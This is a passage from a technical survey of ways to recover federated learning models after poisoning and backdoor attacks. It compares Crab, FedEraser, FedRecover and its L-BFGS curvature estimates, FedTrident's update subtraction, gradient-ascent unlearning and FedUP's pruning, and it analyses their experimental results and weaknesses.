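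With the same share of attackers, Crab recovered to 78.97% on Fashion-MNIST and 46.61% on CIFAR-10. After untargeted attacks, it reached 89.43% on MNIST, 87.67% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.07% on CIFAR-10. Jiang, Shen and colleagues call Crab "certified" because they also prove that, under certain assumptions, the distance between the recovered model and a retrained one has an upper bound.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues also varied what the server stored and where it restarted. Keeping only 30% of the rounds in each window gave the lowest accuracy and left an attack success rate of nearly 15%, so Crab can discard only some of its history. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by less than a point (81.33% to 80.48%), but raising it to 0.9 made accuracy unstable and noticeably lower, because the starting model already contained the backdoor. Crab also restarts earlier when there are more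 attackers, at the second or third round when they are half of the clients, compared with around the fifth to seventh when they are few.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues ran FedEraser with every round saved and treated it as an upper limit on how accurate Crab could be. Crab's loss came close to FedEraser's after about 20 rounds.

### When attackers decide which clients Crab keeps

Crab selects clients whose updates agree with the aggregate, and it does so during training, before anyone knows which clients are malicious. But the aggregate includes the attackers' updates. If attackers are numerous, or multiply their updates by a large factor as in many backdoor attacks, they can pull the aggregate towards their own updates. Those updates then score well, and the server discards the updates from honest clients that disagree most with the aggregate.

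The possible loss is easy to calculate for the 20 clients in Crab's experiments, of which the server keeps 14:

| Malicious clients | Honest clients | Honest clients kept if attackers rank highest | Honest clients kept if attackers rank lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

In the worst case, with ten attackers, only four honest clients can help recover the model in a given round. The server can't use the other six, even if they are available, because it has no stored length to calibrate their new updates. With non-IID data, the recovery could lose most examples of some classes.

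Attackers that rank low cause a different problem, because the server doesn't store their updates and so cannot measure their effect. Jiang, Shen and colleagues note that the sensitivity to such attackers is zero and infer that their impact was negligible. That inference is wrong in general, because cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of the aggregate, and even a completely misaligned update can change the aggregate a great deal.

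The one-parameter example shows this. In round one, the honest clients send $-10$ each, the attacker sends $+8$ and the aggregate is $-4$. If the server keeps two of the three clients, it keeps the honest ones, and the same happens in round two. Removing the attacker from the stored history after detection therefore changes nothing. The measured sensitivity is zero, and the rule accepts the latest poisoned model, at 3.33, with no recovery, even though the attacker had cut the first step from 5 to 2. If the server had stored all three updates, the aggregate for round one would have been $-4$ with the attacker and $-10$ without it. The difference of 6 is above the limit of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, so Crab would have correctly gone back to the initial model.

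The server could probably fix this weakness by saving each round's inner products between every pair of client updates before deleting any of them. With 20 clients, that is only 210 numbers per round, enough to calculate the effect of leaving out any group of clients. The server would still lack the discarded honest updates, but it would restart from the right place.

It is unclear how often either problem occurs in practice. In one of Crab's tests, accuracy declined when the server kept 80% of the clients instead of 70%, so discarding the clients that agreed least did no harm there. However, the untargeted attack in these experiments was mild. It was based on an attack by Fang and colleagues, but it added random noise to a tenth of the parameters or replaced them with random numbers. Random changes are much less likely to dominate the aggregate than the directed changes in the original attack.

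### Both methods against the same attackers

*FedUP* states that FedEraser cannot work with malicious clients or remove several clients at once. This seems too strong, because FedEraser needs nothing from the clients it removes, and the server can leave out several clients' stored updates as easily as one client's.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* tested this case. Six of 20 clients attacked a model trained on MNIST for 200 rounds with FedAvg, and all clients had similarly distributed data. The untargeted attack was the one by Fang and colleagues.

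| Model | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 70.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 1.1% |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% |

Both methods removed nearly all of a backdoor that had worked almost perfectly, so calibration can deal with attackers. But both lost more accuracy than the early FedEraser results suggest, even though high accuracy is easy to reach on this dataset. After the backdoor attack, recovery lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4 to 6 points.

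FedEraser's result was also further from retraining after the backdoor attack than after the untargeted attack. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about step lengths, so distorted lengths are probably not its main source of error here. FedEraser saved no time in this comparison because it had to repeat all 200 rounds.

### Later variants

Recent work mostly keeps the calibration rule and changes the rest of the method. *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (2026) applies FedEraser in a system where a base station acts as the server and calibrates its users' updates. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes FRU, a method for recommendation systems that has devices record compact updates, which it later replays and adjusts. SIFU, one of the methods that *BadFU* (2025) attacks, uses a sensitivity threshold to choose a restart point, much as Crab does,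 but then simply trains for a few more rounds.

*Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation* (Jiang, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with Crab, addresses the privacy risk of storing client updates. In its method, FedADP, each client caps the length of its update and adds random noise before sending it. The server chooses rounds by comparing the parameters of successive models, so it no longer needs training data for that step. It still chooses clients by their agreement with the aggregate, so attackers can still influence that choice.

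Noise makes it harder to reuse the length of stored updates. If the noise in each of a million parameters is typically a hundredth of the maximum update length, the noise vector as a whole is ten times that maximum. FedADP's new calibration step adjusts both the length and the direction of the stored updates.

Nguyen and Pham go some way towards correcting the bias in client selection with PDF, their method for retraining with fewer clients. PDF ranks clients only after the server knows whom to remove, and gives client $i$ the score

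$$a\, s_i + (1-a)(1-c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the client's agreement with the global model, $c_i$ is its similarity to the removed clients and $a$ sets the balance. If attackers had controlled the global model's direction completely, $s_i$ and $c_i$ would be almost equal. With $a = 0.5$, every client would then get nearly the same score. The ranking would be useless in that case, but at least it wouldn't favour the clients that had agreed with the attackers. Crab could use a similar score only if it kept some record of every client, including those whose full updates it discards.

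## Estimating what honest clients would have sent: FedRecover

With calibration, every remaining client has to train again in each saved round, because the server reuses only the length of the stored update. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover (posted in 2022, published in 2023) to spare clients most of that work. In about nine rounds out of ten, the server estimates the whole update, including its direction. Clients compute real updates only in the other rounds, to stop the server's estimates from drifting.

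FedRecover requires the server to have stored every global model and every client's update from every round. After removing the flagged clients, the server returns to the initial model and repeats the original number of rounds with the same learning rate and aggregation rule. In each round, it either estimates the remaining clients' updates or asks the clients for real ones, then aggregates them.

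### Correcting a stored update

A stored update is wrong for recovery because the client computed it on a poisoned model. But the server has both that model and the recovering one, so it can compute the exact difference between them. If it could also determine how the client's gradient changes between the two models, it could compute what the client would send now.

Let $\bar w_t$ be the original global model in round $t$, $\bar g_t^i$ the update that client $i$ sent in that round, and $\hat w_t$ the recovering model. The client's new update would be

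$$g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $H_t^i$ is the Hessian of the client's loss, averaged along the straight line between the two models:

$$H_t^i = \int_0^1 H_i\big(\bar w_t + z(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)\big)\,dz$$

The Hessian describes how quickly the gradient, the slope of the loss for each parameter, changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the models gives the change in the gradient. Similarly, a car's current speed is its earlier speed plus its average acceleration times the time elapsed.

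The equation is exact if the gradient changes smoothly, which isn't always the case in neural networks. For example, one of the networks in the FedRecover experiments uses ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

In the one-parameter example, an honest client's gradient is $w - 10$. It rises by 1 whenever $w$ rises by 1, so the Hessian is 1 everywhere. Both runs start at 0, which means that the stored updates of $-10$ are correct in round one and the recovering model moves to 5. In round two, the stored update is $-8$ and the original model was at 2, so the estimate is

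$$-8 + 1 \times (5 - 2) = -5$$

This is exactly what an honest client would send at 5. The model moves to $5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$, the correct value, whereas replay and FedEraser both gave 9. In round three, the estimate is $-6.67 + (7.5 - 3.33) = -2.5$, and the model moves to 8.75, as in honest training. With the true Hessian, the server could recover this model without contacting any clients.

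### Approximating the Hessian with L-BFGS

In practice, the server cannot calculate the Hessian, because it depends on the client's private data. The Hessian would also be far too large. The network that Cao and colleagues trained on the Purchase dataset has about 718,000 parameters, so each client's Hessian would have about 515 billion entries, and the server would need a new one for every estimate.

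The equation requires only the product of the Hessian and one vector, $\hat w_t - \bar w_t$. The server can approximate this product with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates curvature from a few past changes in the gradient.

Whenever a client computes a real update during recovery, the server can calculate two differences:

$$\Delta w = \hat w_t - \bar w_t, \qquad \Delta g = g_t^i - \bar g_t^i$$

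Since $\Delta g = H_t^i\,\Delta w$, each pair measures the effect of the Hessian in one direction. If the server has one pair, L-BFGS estimates the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$ as

$$\tilde H v = \sigma v - \sigma\,\frac{\Delta w \cdot v}{\Delta w \cdot \Delta w}\,\Delta w + \frac{\Delta g \cdot v}{\Delta g \cdot \Delta w}\,\Delta g, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Delta g \cdot \Delta w}{\Delta w \cdot \Delta w}$$

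The first term gives every direction an assumed curvature of $\sigma$. The second removes that assumed value in the direction the server has measured, and the third adds the measured value in its place. If $v$ equals $\Delta w$, the formula returns exactly $\Delta g$.

In the one-parameter example, a real update in round two gives $\Delta w = 5 - 2 = 3$ and $\Delta g = -5 - (-8) = 3$. The ratio is 1, which is the true Hessian, so the server can estimate every later round correctly. But a model with many parameters can have a different curvature in each direction. Suppose the true curvature is 1 for one parameter and 4 for another, and the server only has data from changes in the first. If the second then moves by 1, L-BFGS estimates that the slope along it changes by 1, when the actual change is 4.

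FedRecover keeps two pairs per client by default. Using them requires solving a system of four equations, but most of the computation is still simple multiplication. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) puts the count at about 13 operations per parameter.

This part of FedRecover is based on DeltaGrad, whose public L-BFGS code Cao and colleagues used. DeltaGrad removes individual records from a model trained on data held in one place. During retraining, it estimates the gradient over the full dataset and subtracts the exact gradient of the deleted records. An FL server cannot do this because it has no access to the records, so FedRecover estimates each remaining client's gradient separately.

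Each client also needs its own curvature estimate. FLDetector predicts updates with the same equation but uses one approximate Hessian for all clients. That may be enough to detect suspicious behaviour, but when Cao and colleagues tried it for recovery, accuracy was sometimes close to random guessing.

### Why errors build up

An error in one round changes the model for the next. The server must then estimate the gradient at a point that honest training would not have reached, using increasingly outdated curvature measurements.

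The one-parameter example shows how much a wrong Hessian can matter. Suppose the server uses a fixed value $h$ instead of 1. After many rounds, the poisoned model was close to 6 and the honest clients' stored updates were close to $-4$. The server's estimate is then $-4 + h(w - 6)$, which is zero at

$$w = 6 + \frac{4}{h}$$

If $h = 1$, the model settles at the correct value, 10. If $h = 0.8$, it settles at 11, and if $h = 0.5$, at 14. More estimated rounds don't correct this error, since the model is already where the estimated gradient is zero. If $h = 0$, FedRecover is the same as replay and the model grows without limit. If $h$ is above 4, recovery also fails, because each step overshoots by more than the last.

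Cao and colleagues prove that FedRecover stays close to retraining if the loss is strongly convex and the L-BFGS error has an upper bound. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them. Wu and colleagues' version for neural networks uses estimates only where the loss appears to be locally convex and calculates exact gradients elsewhere. They also used exact gradients for the first quarter of the iterations and every second one after that, so retraining a two-layer network was only about 1.4 times as fast as it was without estimates. FedRecover has no convexity check and uses far fewer exact rounds, so it depends heavily on its four safeguards.

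### The four safeguards

The first safeguard is a warm-up, in which all remaining clients compute real updates for the first $T_w$ rounds (20 by default). This gives the recovering model an accurate start and supplies the first pairs for L-BFGS. The warm-up must last more rounds than the server keeps pairs, partly because both runs begin from the same model, so the first difference is zero and contains no information about curvature.

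After that, clients compute real updates once every $T_c$ rounds (10 by default), which Cao and colleagues call periodic correction. A correction moves the model in the right direction for one round, but it probably helps more by giving the server a new curvature measurement. In the example with $h = 0.8$, one exact round moves the model from 11 to 10.5. If the server kept the same $h$, the model would be back within 0.01 of 11 after nine estimated rounds. With the new pair, the server would correct $h$ to 1, and the later estimates would be correct.

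Abnormality fixing deals with estimates that are suspiciously large. If any parameter in a client's estimated update exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in size, the server asks that client for a real update. It sets the threshold from the stored history:

1. For each original round $t$, it collects the remaining clients' stored updates and finds a value $\tau_t$ that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of their parameters exceed.
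2. It sets $\tau$ to the largest $\tau_t$ from any round.

The default $\alpha$ is one in a million. With 80 remaining clients and the Purchase network, each round has about 57 million stored values, so at most 57 of them can exceed $\tau$. The right $\alpha$ probably depends on the size of the model. A network with ten million parameters could have an average of ten values per client above $\tau$ in the round that sets it, and a single one triggers a request, so keeping the default might lead to many unnecessary requests. The check also misses estimates of normal size that point in the wrong direction.

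As Cao and colleagues describe FedRecover, the server saves a new $\Delta g$ whenever a client sends a real update, but it saves a new $\Delta w$ only when all clients do. After an abnormality fix, it could therefore pair a gradient difference from one round with a model difference from another. In the example, combining $\Delta g = 4.17$ from round three with $\Delta w = 3$ from round two gives a Hessian of 1.39 instead of 1, and the model would settle at 8.88. The server can easily avoid this by saving the matching $\Delta w$ for each client, since it knows both global models in every round.

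The last safeguard, final tuning, makes the last $T_f$ rounds (5 by default) exact. This removes much of the error left after the final estimate. In the example, each exact round halves the distance to 10, so five rounds would bring a model at 11 down to 10.03.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison to each client's own history. In the first version of its method, UnlearnGuard, the server accepts an estimate only if it is no farther from any of the client's recent stored updates than the two most distant of those updates are from each other. This can catch errors that a size limit would miss, but it may also reject good estimates. Late in the one-parameter example, the stored gradients are all close to $-4$ while the correct gradient is close to 0, so the server would reject even a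 perfect estimate and contact the client in every round.

A second version compares directions. It accepts an estimate if

$$\max_{t_1}\cos(\hat g_t^i, \bar g_{t_1}^i) \le \max_{t_2,t_3}\cos(\bar g_{t_2}^i, \bar g_{t_3}^i)$$

where the maximums cover recent rounds. The printed condition cannot reject anything, because $t_2$ and $t_3$ can be the same round, which makes the right-hand side 1. Even if they had to differ, an estimate pointing in the opposite direction from every stored update would normally pass. The inequality presumably needs to set a minimum similarity instead.

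### How many rounds need clients

Without abnormality fixing, the number of exact rounds in a run of $T$ rounds is

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

For 2,000 rounds with the default settings, this gives

$$20 + 5 + \left\lfloor \frac{1975}{10} \right\rfloor = 222$$

Retraining would need all 2,000, so FedRecover saves each client 88.9% of its computation and communication. In a long run, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from periodic correction:

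| Rounds per correction ($T_c$) | Exact rounds out of 2,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | 79.0% |
| 10 | 222 | 88.9% |
| 20 | 123 | 93.9% |
| 50 | 64 | 96.8% |

Correcting less often soon brings diminishing returns. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, error rates hardly changed for $T_c$ up to 10 but began to rise somewhere above 10. The default therefore seems sensible for that setting, since doubling it would save only 5 more percentage points.

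Abnormality fixing usually adds only a little to the clients' work. In recovery from a backdoor attack on MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation, the reduction in work for individual clients ranged from 88.5% to 88.9%. The top of that range matches the formula, so some clients received few or no extra requests, while the busiest received about eight.

### FedRecover's main results

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase and Human Activity Recognition (HAR), a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people. Each person in HAR was one client, and the other datasets had 100 clients each. The aggregation rules were FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean.

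By default, 20% of clients were malicious and attacked in every round, using either the untargeted attack by Fang and colleagues or a backdoor attack. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and every client's data and updates. Unless stated otherwise, the detector had found all the malicious clients before recovery began.

FedRecover's error rates and attack success rates were similar to those of retraining across the four datasets. On MNIST, with the default settings, the results were as follows:

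| Aggregation rule | Error after untargeted attack | Saving | Error after backdoor attack | Attack success rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5% | 88% | 6% | 0% | 89% |
| Median | 8% | 87% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Trimmed mean | 7% | 88% | 9% | 1% | 89% |

Wang and colleagues later used a very similar MNIST setup, in which retraining gave error rates of 5% to 7%. FedRecover's results are close to those rates, though perhaps slightly worse with the median and trimmed mean.

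The low attack success rates for those two rules are weaker evidence of successful recovery than they seem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor had a 99% success rate against FedAvg but only 1% against the median and trimmed mean, even before recovery. If the same was true in Cao and colleagues' experiments, two of the three cases had no working backdoor to remove.

A test with 40 malicious clients out of 100 is more informative. The trimmed mean discarded the 20 largest and 20 smallest values for each parameter, so 40 attackers pushing in the same direction could still influence the result. The poisoned model gave every triggered image the attacker's label. Retraining and FedRecover both reduced the attack success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7%, but FedRecover required 88% less work from clients than retraining.

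Replay requires nothing from clients, but it did little better than random guessing. Wang and colleagues found error rates of 85% to 90%, where guessing among ten digits would give 90%. After the backdoor attacks, replay had an attack success rate of 0%, but this isn't evidence of a successful recovery because the models could hardly recognise anything.

The estimated rounds are necessary too. Running only the scheduled exact rounds produced undertrained models with attack success rates of 8% to 18%. No attacker took part in those rounds, so the models were probably just misclassifying triggered images along with many others.

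As client datasets became more different (more non-IID), FedRecover's estimates after the untargeted attack exceeded the threshold more often, so clients had to send more real updates. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining, although both methods had relatively high error rates when the data differed most.

### What happens without each safeguard

Cao and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time and, on two datasets, repeated the recovery from the untargeted attack. They couldn't remove the warm-up, because L-BFGS needs the client updates collected during it.

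| Version | MNIST error | MNIST saving | Purchase error | Purchase saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedRecover | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |

Periodic correction matters most on both datasets. Without it, the saving on MNIST was 93%, while the formula gives almost 99%. Bad estimates must therefore have triggered the abnormality check in more than 100 rounds for the average client, yet the error rate was still 37%.

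Final tuning made little difference on MNIST, but on Purchase it cut the error rate from 18% to 13%. It also made the results there more consistent across ten repeated runs. Final tuning takes only five exact rounds, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Abnormality fixing shows the opposite pattern, with a large benefit on MNIST and almost none on Purchase. Random sampling might explain part of the difference. The equation behind FedRecover assumes that a client's gradient depends only on the model it receives. In the MNIST experiments, though, each update came from a mini-batch of 32 images, while the average client had 600. If the client draws a different batch during recovery, $\Delta g$ includes a random difference between the two batches as well as the effect of the new model. This can badly distort the curvature estimate, especially if the two models are close.

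On Purchase, the batch size was 2,000, but each client had only 1,800 records. Clients could use all their data in every round, so the gradients had no sampling noise. The networks also differed between the two datasets, so this comparison alone can't show how much the noise mattered.

Sampling noise is also a concern because DeltaGrad's theoretical error for mini-batch training grows as batches get smaller. Its experiments used batches of more than 10,000 records, and Wu and colleagues left smaller ones for future work. Clients in FedRecover could avoid much of the problem by recording which examples they used in each round and reusing them during recovery. This would take little storage if they saved only the seed of their random number generator.

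### When clients train for several steps

FedRecover treats a client update as a single gradient. This suits its own experiments but not the original FedAvg, in which clients take several local steps before sending each update. For example, a client with 600 records, a batch size of 32 and five passes over its data would take 95 steps.

The client then sends the difference between the model it received and the model it has after local training. *FDA-Opt* (2025) and *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) call this a pseudo-gradient. A server can use it like a gradient to update the global model, but it isn't the gradient of the client's loss at the model the client received. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023), a study of attacks that reconstruct private data, notes that the mismatch grows with the number of local steps, even if the update is rescaled.

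FedRecover's basic idea could still work. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* describes a client's local training as a function that takes in the global model and returns a trained one. If this function is smooth, the server can correct a stored multi-step update in the same way as a stored gradient, but it needs a different matrix from the Hessian. For $E$ local steps with learning rate $\eta_\ell$, the matrix at a given starting model is

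$$J = I - (I - \eta_\ell H_{E-1})\cdots(I - \eta_\ell H_1)(I - \eta_\ell H_0)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian after $k$ local steps. As before, the server would need the average of this matrix along the line between the original and recovering models.

In the one-parameter example, five local steps with a learning rate of 0.5 give $J = 1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$. The server could measure this value from one pair of differences, just as it measured the Hessian, and its later estimates would be exact.

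With more parameters, L-BFGS may be unable to represent $J$ correctly, however good its measurements are. A Hessian is symmetric, meaning that the effect of parameter A on the slope for parameter B is the same as the effect of B on the slope for A. L-BFGS relies on this and always produces a symmetric approximation, but the product of several different Hessians generally isn't symmetric. FedRecover might work well when clients take only a few small steps, because $J$ is then close to $\eta_\ell$ times the sum of the Hessians, which is symmetric, but the approximation could be poor with 95 steps.

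Rescaling the update doesn't solve this. *FedSSO* (2022), a method for speeding up ordinary federated training, divides the change in the global model by the learning rate and the number of local steps to get an average gradient. It treats this average as the gradient at some other point, called a lighthouse point. To use this in FedRecover, the server would need to know where that point was in both the original run and the recovery.

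FedRecover did worse in two tests with more local training than in its original experiments. Jiang and colleagues used five local training rounds and found that FedRecover's loss was unstable, with frequent extreme values. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, clients trained for five local epochs on MNIST. FedRecover reached 92.7% accuracy after the untargeted attack and 90.4% after the backdoor attack, while retraining reached 97.8% in both cases. FedRecover did remove the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 0.5%.

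These results fit the concern about local steps, but neither test isolates local steps as the cause. Both tests were much shorter than the 2,000 rounds that Cao and colleagues used for MNIST. The second had 200 rounds, so ten rounds between corrections covered 5% of the training instead of 0.5%, and the curvature could change much more in that time. Its clients also used momentum, which makes each local step depend on earlier ones. The test by Jiang and colleagues had 40 rounds, and 26 of them would be exact with FedRecover's default settings. A clearer experiment would vary the number of local steps, adjust the correction period to match, and keep everything else fixed.

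Later methods based on FedRecover mostly address other problems. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to networks without a central server. Clients split their stored updates into encrypted shares so that no single participant can read the updates. They then use the shares to calculate the curvature estimates together. Each client still contributes one gradient per round, as in UnlearnGuard.

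Starfish, the method in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024), divides the work between two servers and uses only selected rounds. It multiplies stored gradients by an approximate inverse Hessian, whereas FedRecover adds a correction based on the Hessian. Cao and colleagues had ruled out inverse versions of L-BFGS for FedRecover. Starfish doesn't address the problem of several local steps either.

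*SIFU* (2022) allows several local steps, but it retrains from an earlier model instead of estimating updates. Its review of earlier work found few methods with theoretical guarantees for FedAvg, especially for non-convex losses. An operator whose clients train for several epochs per round should therefore test FedRecover on a simulated attack before relying on it, and may need to schedule corrections much more often than every ten rounds.

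## Repairing the poisoned model in place

The server can keep the poisoned model and try to remove only what the attackers added. Retraining, FedEraser and FedRecover all discard that model and restart from the initial one.

The main argument for repairing the poisoned model is that most clients were honest, so most of what it learned is probably sound. This is clearest after a backdoor attack. In the FLDetector experiment on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classified ordinary images as well as a clean one, so retraining from scratch would repeat all of training to remove one false association. Repair saves less after a strong untargeted attack. In the one-parameter example, the right answer is 10, a long attack holds the model near 6, and a fresh model starts at 0. Each honest round halves the remaining distance to 10, so keeping the poisoned model saves only about 1.3 rounds.

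Repair also needs little stored history and can restore service sooner than retraining, sometimes after only a few rounds. But it starts from parameters the attackers helped to set, so it may keep traces of the attack that a retrained model cannot have.

### Subtracting the attackers' updates

Subtracting the attacker's stored updates gave 6 instead of 7.5 in the one-parameter example, partly because subtraction doesn't account for the attacker's effect on later honest updates. Some recent methods are designed to keep this error small rather than eliminate it.

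Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, apply subtraction to a system in which vehicles learn to classify road conditions from camera images. The attackers relabel pictures of dangerous roads, for example changing "water" to "dry", so that cars underestimate the hazard. If $M$ clients take part in each round, the model without attacker $a$ would be

$$w' = w_0 + \frac{M}{M-1}\sum_t \Delta_t - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_t \Delta_t^a + \sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

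where $\Delta_t$ is the change in the global model in round $t$, $\Delta_t^a$ is the change the attacker sent, and $\varepsilon_t$ corrects for the attacker's effect on the other clients. Without the last sum, this is the same as replaying the stored honest updates. In the example, the other terms give 9, and the corrections would have to add up to $-1.5$ to reach 7.5. FedRecover does most of its work to estimate this missing part.

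FedTrident leaves the corrections out. It also treats $M/(M-1)$ as 1, which is a small error with 20 clients per round. What remains is

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_t \Delta_t^a$$

where $M_a$ is the average number of client models that the server accepted in the rounds where it accepted the attacker's. The server needs only one running total per client, however long training lasts. (The printed algorithm divides by all $M$ selected clients instead, which would subtract too little whenever the server had rejected some of them.)

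Liu and Papadimitratos argue that the missing corrections are small if the server removes an attacker early, and FedTrident tries to remove attackers early. In every round, the server rejects client models that look poisoned and lowers the rating of the clients that sent them. With the default settings, three detections in a row exclude a new client. Rejected models never enter the global model, so the server subtracts only the updates that its detector wrongly accepted. If the server detects an attacker the first three times the attacker participates, it has nothing to subtract.

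The experiments had 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and 60 rounds of training. There was no trigger, so the attack success rate here is the share of images from the dangerous class that the model assigned to the safe one. The following rates are for two of the networks:

| Task and network | Rejecting poisoned models | Also excluding clients | Also subtracting | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
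| Friction, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Material, ResNet-18 | 10.2% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Unevenness, ResNet-18 | 11.2% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Friction, EfficientNet-B1 | 11.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Material, EfficientNet-B1 | 8.6% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Unevenness, EfficientNet-B1 | 11.9% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Subtraction helped in every case, cutting the attack success rate by an average of 2.7 points across all the networks in this test, compared with 4.6 points for excluding the attackers.

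In five of the six cases, the repaired model made the dangerous mistake less often than a model that had never been attacked. This suggests that subtraction overcorrects. Removing the whole update of a client that labelled wet roads as dry makes the model less likely to predict "dry", perhaps by more than honest training would. The averages over all the main experiments fit this explanation. FedTrident recognised the dangerous class more often than the unattacked models did (81.1% against 76.3%), but its overall accuracy was slightly lower (79.1% against 80.3%). That may be a good trade for road safety, but the repaired model still differs from the one honest clients would have trained.

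Subtraction can also damage what the model learned from honest clients, so some methods add a step to restore accuracy. According to *FedUP*, FAST stores every client update and repeatedly subtracts the attackers' contributions as long as accuracy improves, up to a maximum number of attempts. The server then trains the model on a small dataset of its own.

A method that Liu and Papadimitratos call UL instead uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. The poisoned model can act as the teacher and the damaged model as the student. This requires nothing from clients, and it needs no labels because the teacher's outputs replace them. The backdoor shouldn't pass to the student as long as the data contain no triggers, because the teacher then doesn't produce the attacker's answer. However, the server must have suitable data, which *FedUP* describes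 as a serious limitation.

### Reversing the attacker's training

Ordinary training changes a model to reduce its loss on a client's data. Gradient ascent changes the model to increase that loss, so it performs worse on the data. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, have a client run gradient ascent on its own data before it leaves.

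The difficulty is knowing when to stop. The usual loss for classification has no upper limit, so a client that kept increasing it would eventually produce something close to a random model. Halimi and colleagues therefore limit how far the model can move:

$$\max_{w}\; F_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w - w_{\text{ref}}\| \le \delta$$

Here $F_i$ is the departing client's loss and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of the other clients' latest models, which the client can calculate by removing its own model from the global average. The client starts at $w_{\text{ref}}$ and takes steps that increase $F_i$. If a step moves the model more than $\delta$ away from $w_{\text{ref}}$, the client moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the average distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and a random model. The result becomes the new global model, and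 the remaining clients train it for a few more rounds.

The experiments used 5 or 10 clients, one of which had added a trigger to most of its images. With five clients on MNIST, the model reached 95.3% accuracy after one round of further training, and the backdoor worked on 11.4% of triggered images. Retraining took more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.13% accuracy, the clients uploaded 167 MB in total, compared with 453 MB for retraining. The largest saving in any experiment was 24-fold. The server stored no history.

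Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK: Challenges and Opportunities in Federated Unlearning*, found that most published methods leave the removal to the departing client, because only that client has the data to forget. This suits a hospital that wants to withdraw its data, but it is a poor choice against an attacker, who could refuse or return a model with a stronger backdoor. Such a model would be more dangerous than an ordinary malicious update, because the server would use it alone as the new starting point instead of averaging it with many others.

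The server can't easily run gradient ascent on the poisoned data itself, since it has never seen that data. An operator who had caught some triggered inputs could run gradient ascent on those, but training the model on the same inputs with the correct labels would probably be simpler.

### Pruning the weights that attackers changed

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Engineers normally prune the least important weights to make a network smaller. *FedUP* instead prunes the important weights that differ most between honest and malicious clients.

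The server needs only the global model and the clients' models from the last round before removal. It averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models, then gives each weight $j$ a score:

$$s_j = \left(\bar w_j^{\text{mal}} - \bar w_j^{\text{ben}}\right)^2 \cdot |w_j|$$

The first factor measures the disagreement about that weight. The second is the weight's magnitude in the global model, since large weights usually affect the output more. The text refers to magnitude, but the printed algorithm leaves out the absolute value, which would put large negative weights at the bottom of the ranking. In each convolutional and fully connected layer, the server sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in the honest clients' average model. The remaining clients then train as usual, and the pruned weights can grow back.

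The reasoning is that honest clients make only small changes to a nearly finished model, so a weight that the attackers are still pushing in another direction is probably one their attack depends on. Honest clients may depend on the same weight, so pruning also removes some useful knowledge, which the extra training is meant to restore.

The server has to decide how much to prune. *FedUP* recommends a percentage that depends on how similar the clients' data are:

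$$P = (P_{\max} - P_{\min})\,z^5 + P_{\min}$$

where $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the similarity of the last layers of the clients' models. The suggested limits are 1% and 15%. When client data are similar, malicious changes stand out and honest clients can quickly restore anything lost, so the server can prune more. *FedUP* gives a value of about 10% for similar data, where $z$ is 0.98, but the formula gives 13.7%. For non-IID data, where $z$ is 0.78, it gives the stated 5%.

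The experiments used label flipping on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and a backdoor on CIFAR-10. In the backdoor attack, each malicious client put a small white square on 10% of its images. Some of the results were as follows:

| Clients (malicious) | Data | Test accuracy before and after | Poisoned data given the attackers' label: before | After FedUP | After retraining | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
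|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | IID | 75%, 75% | 88% | 2% | 1% | 2 | 33 |
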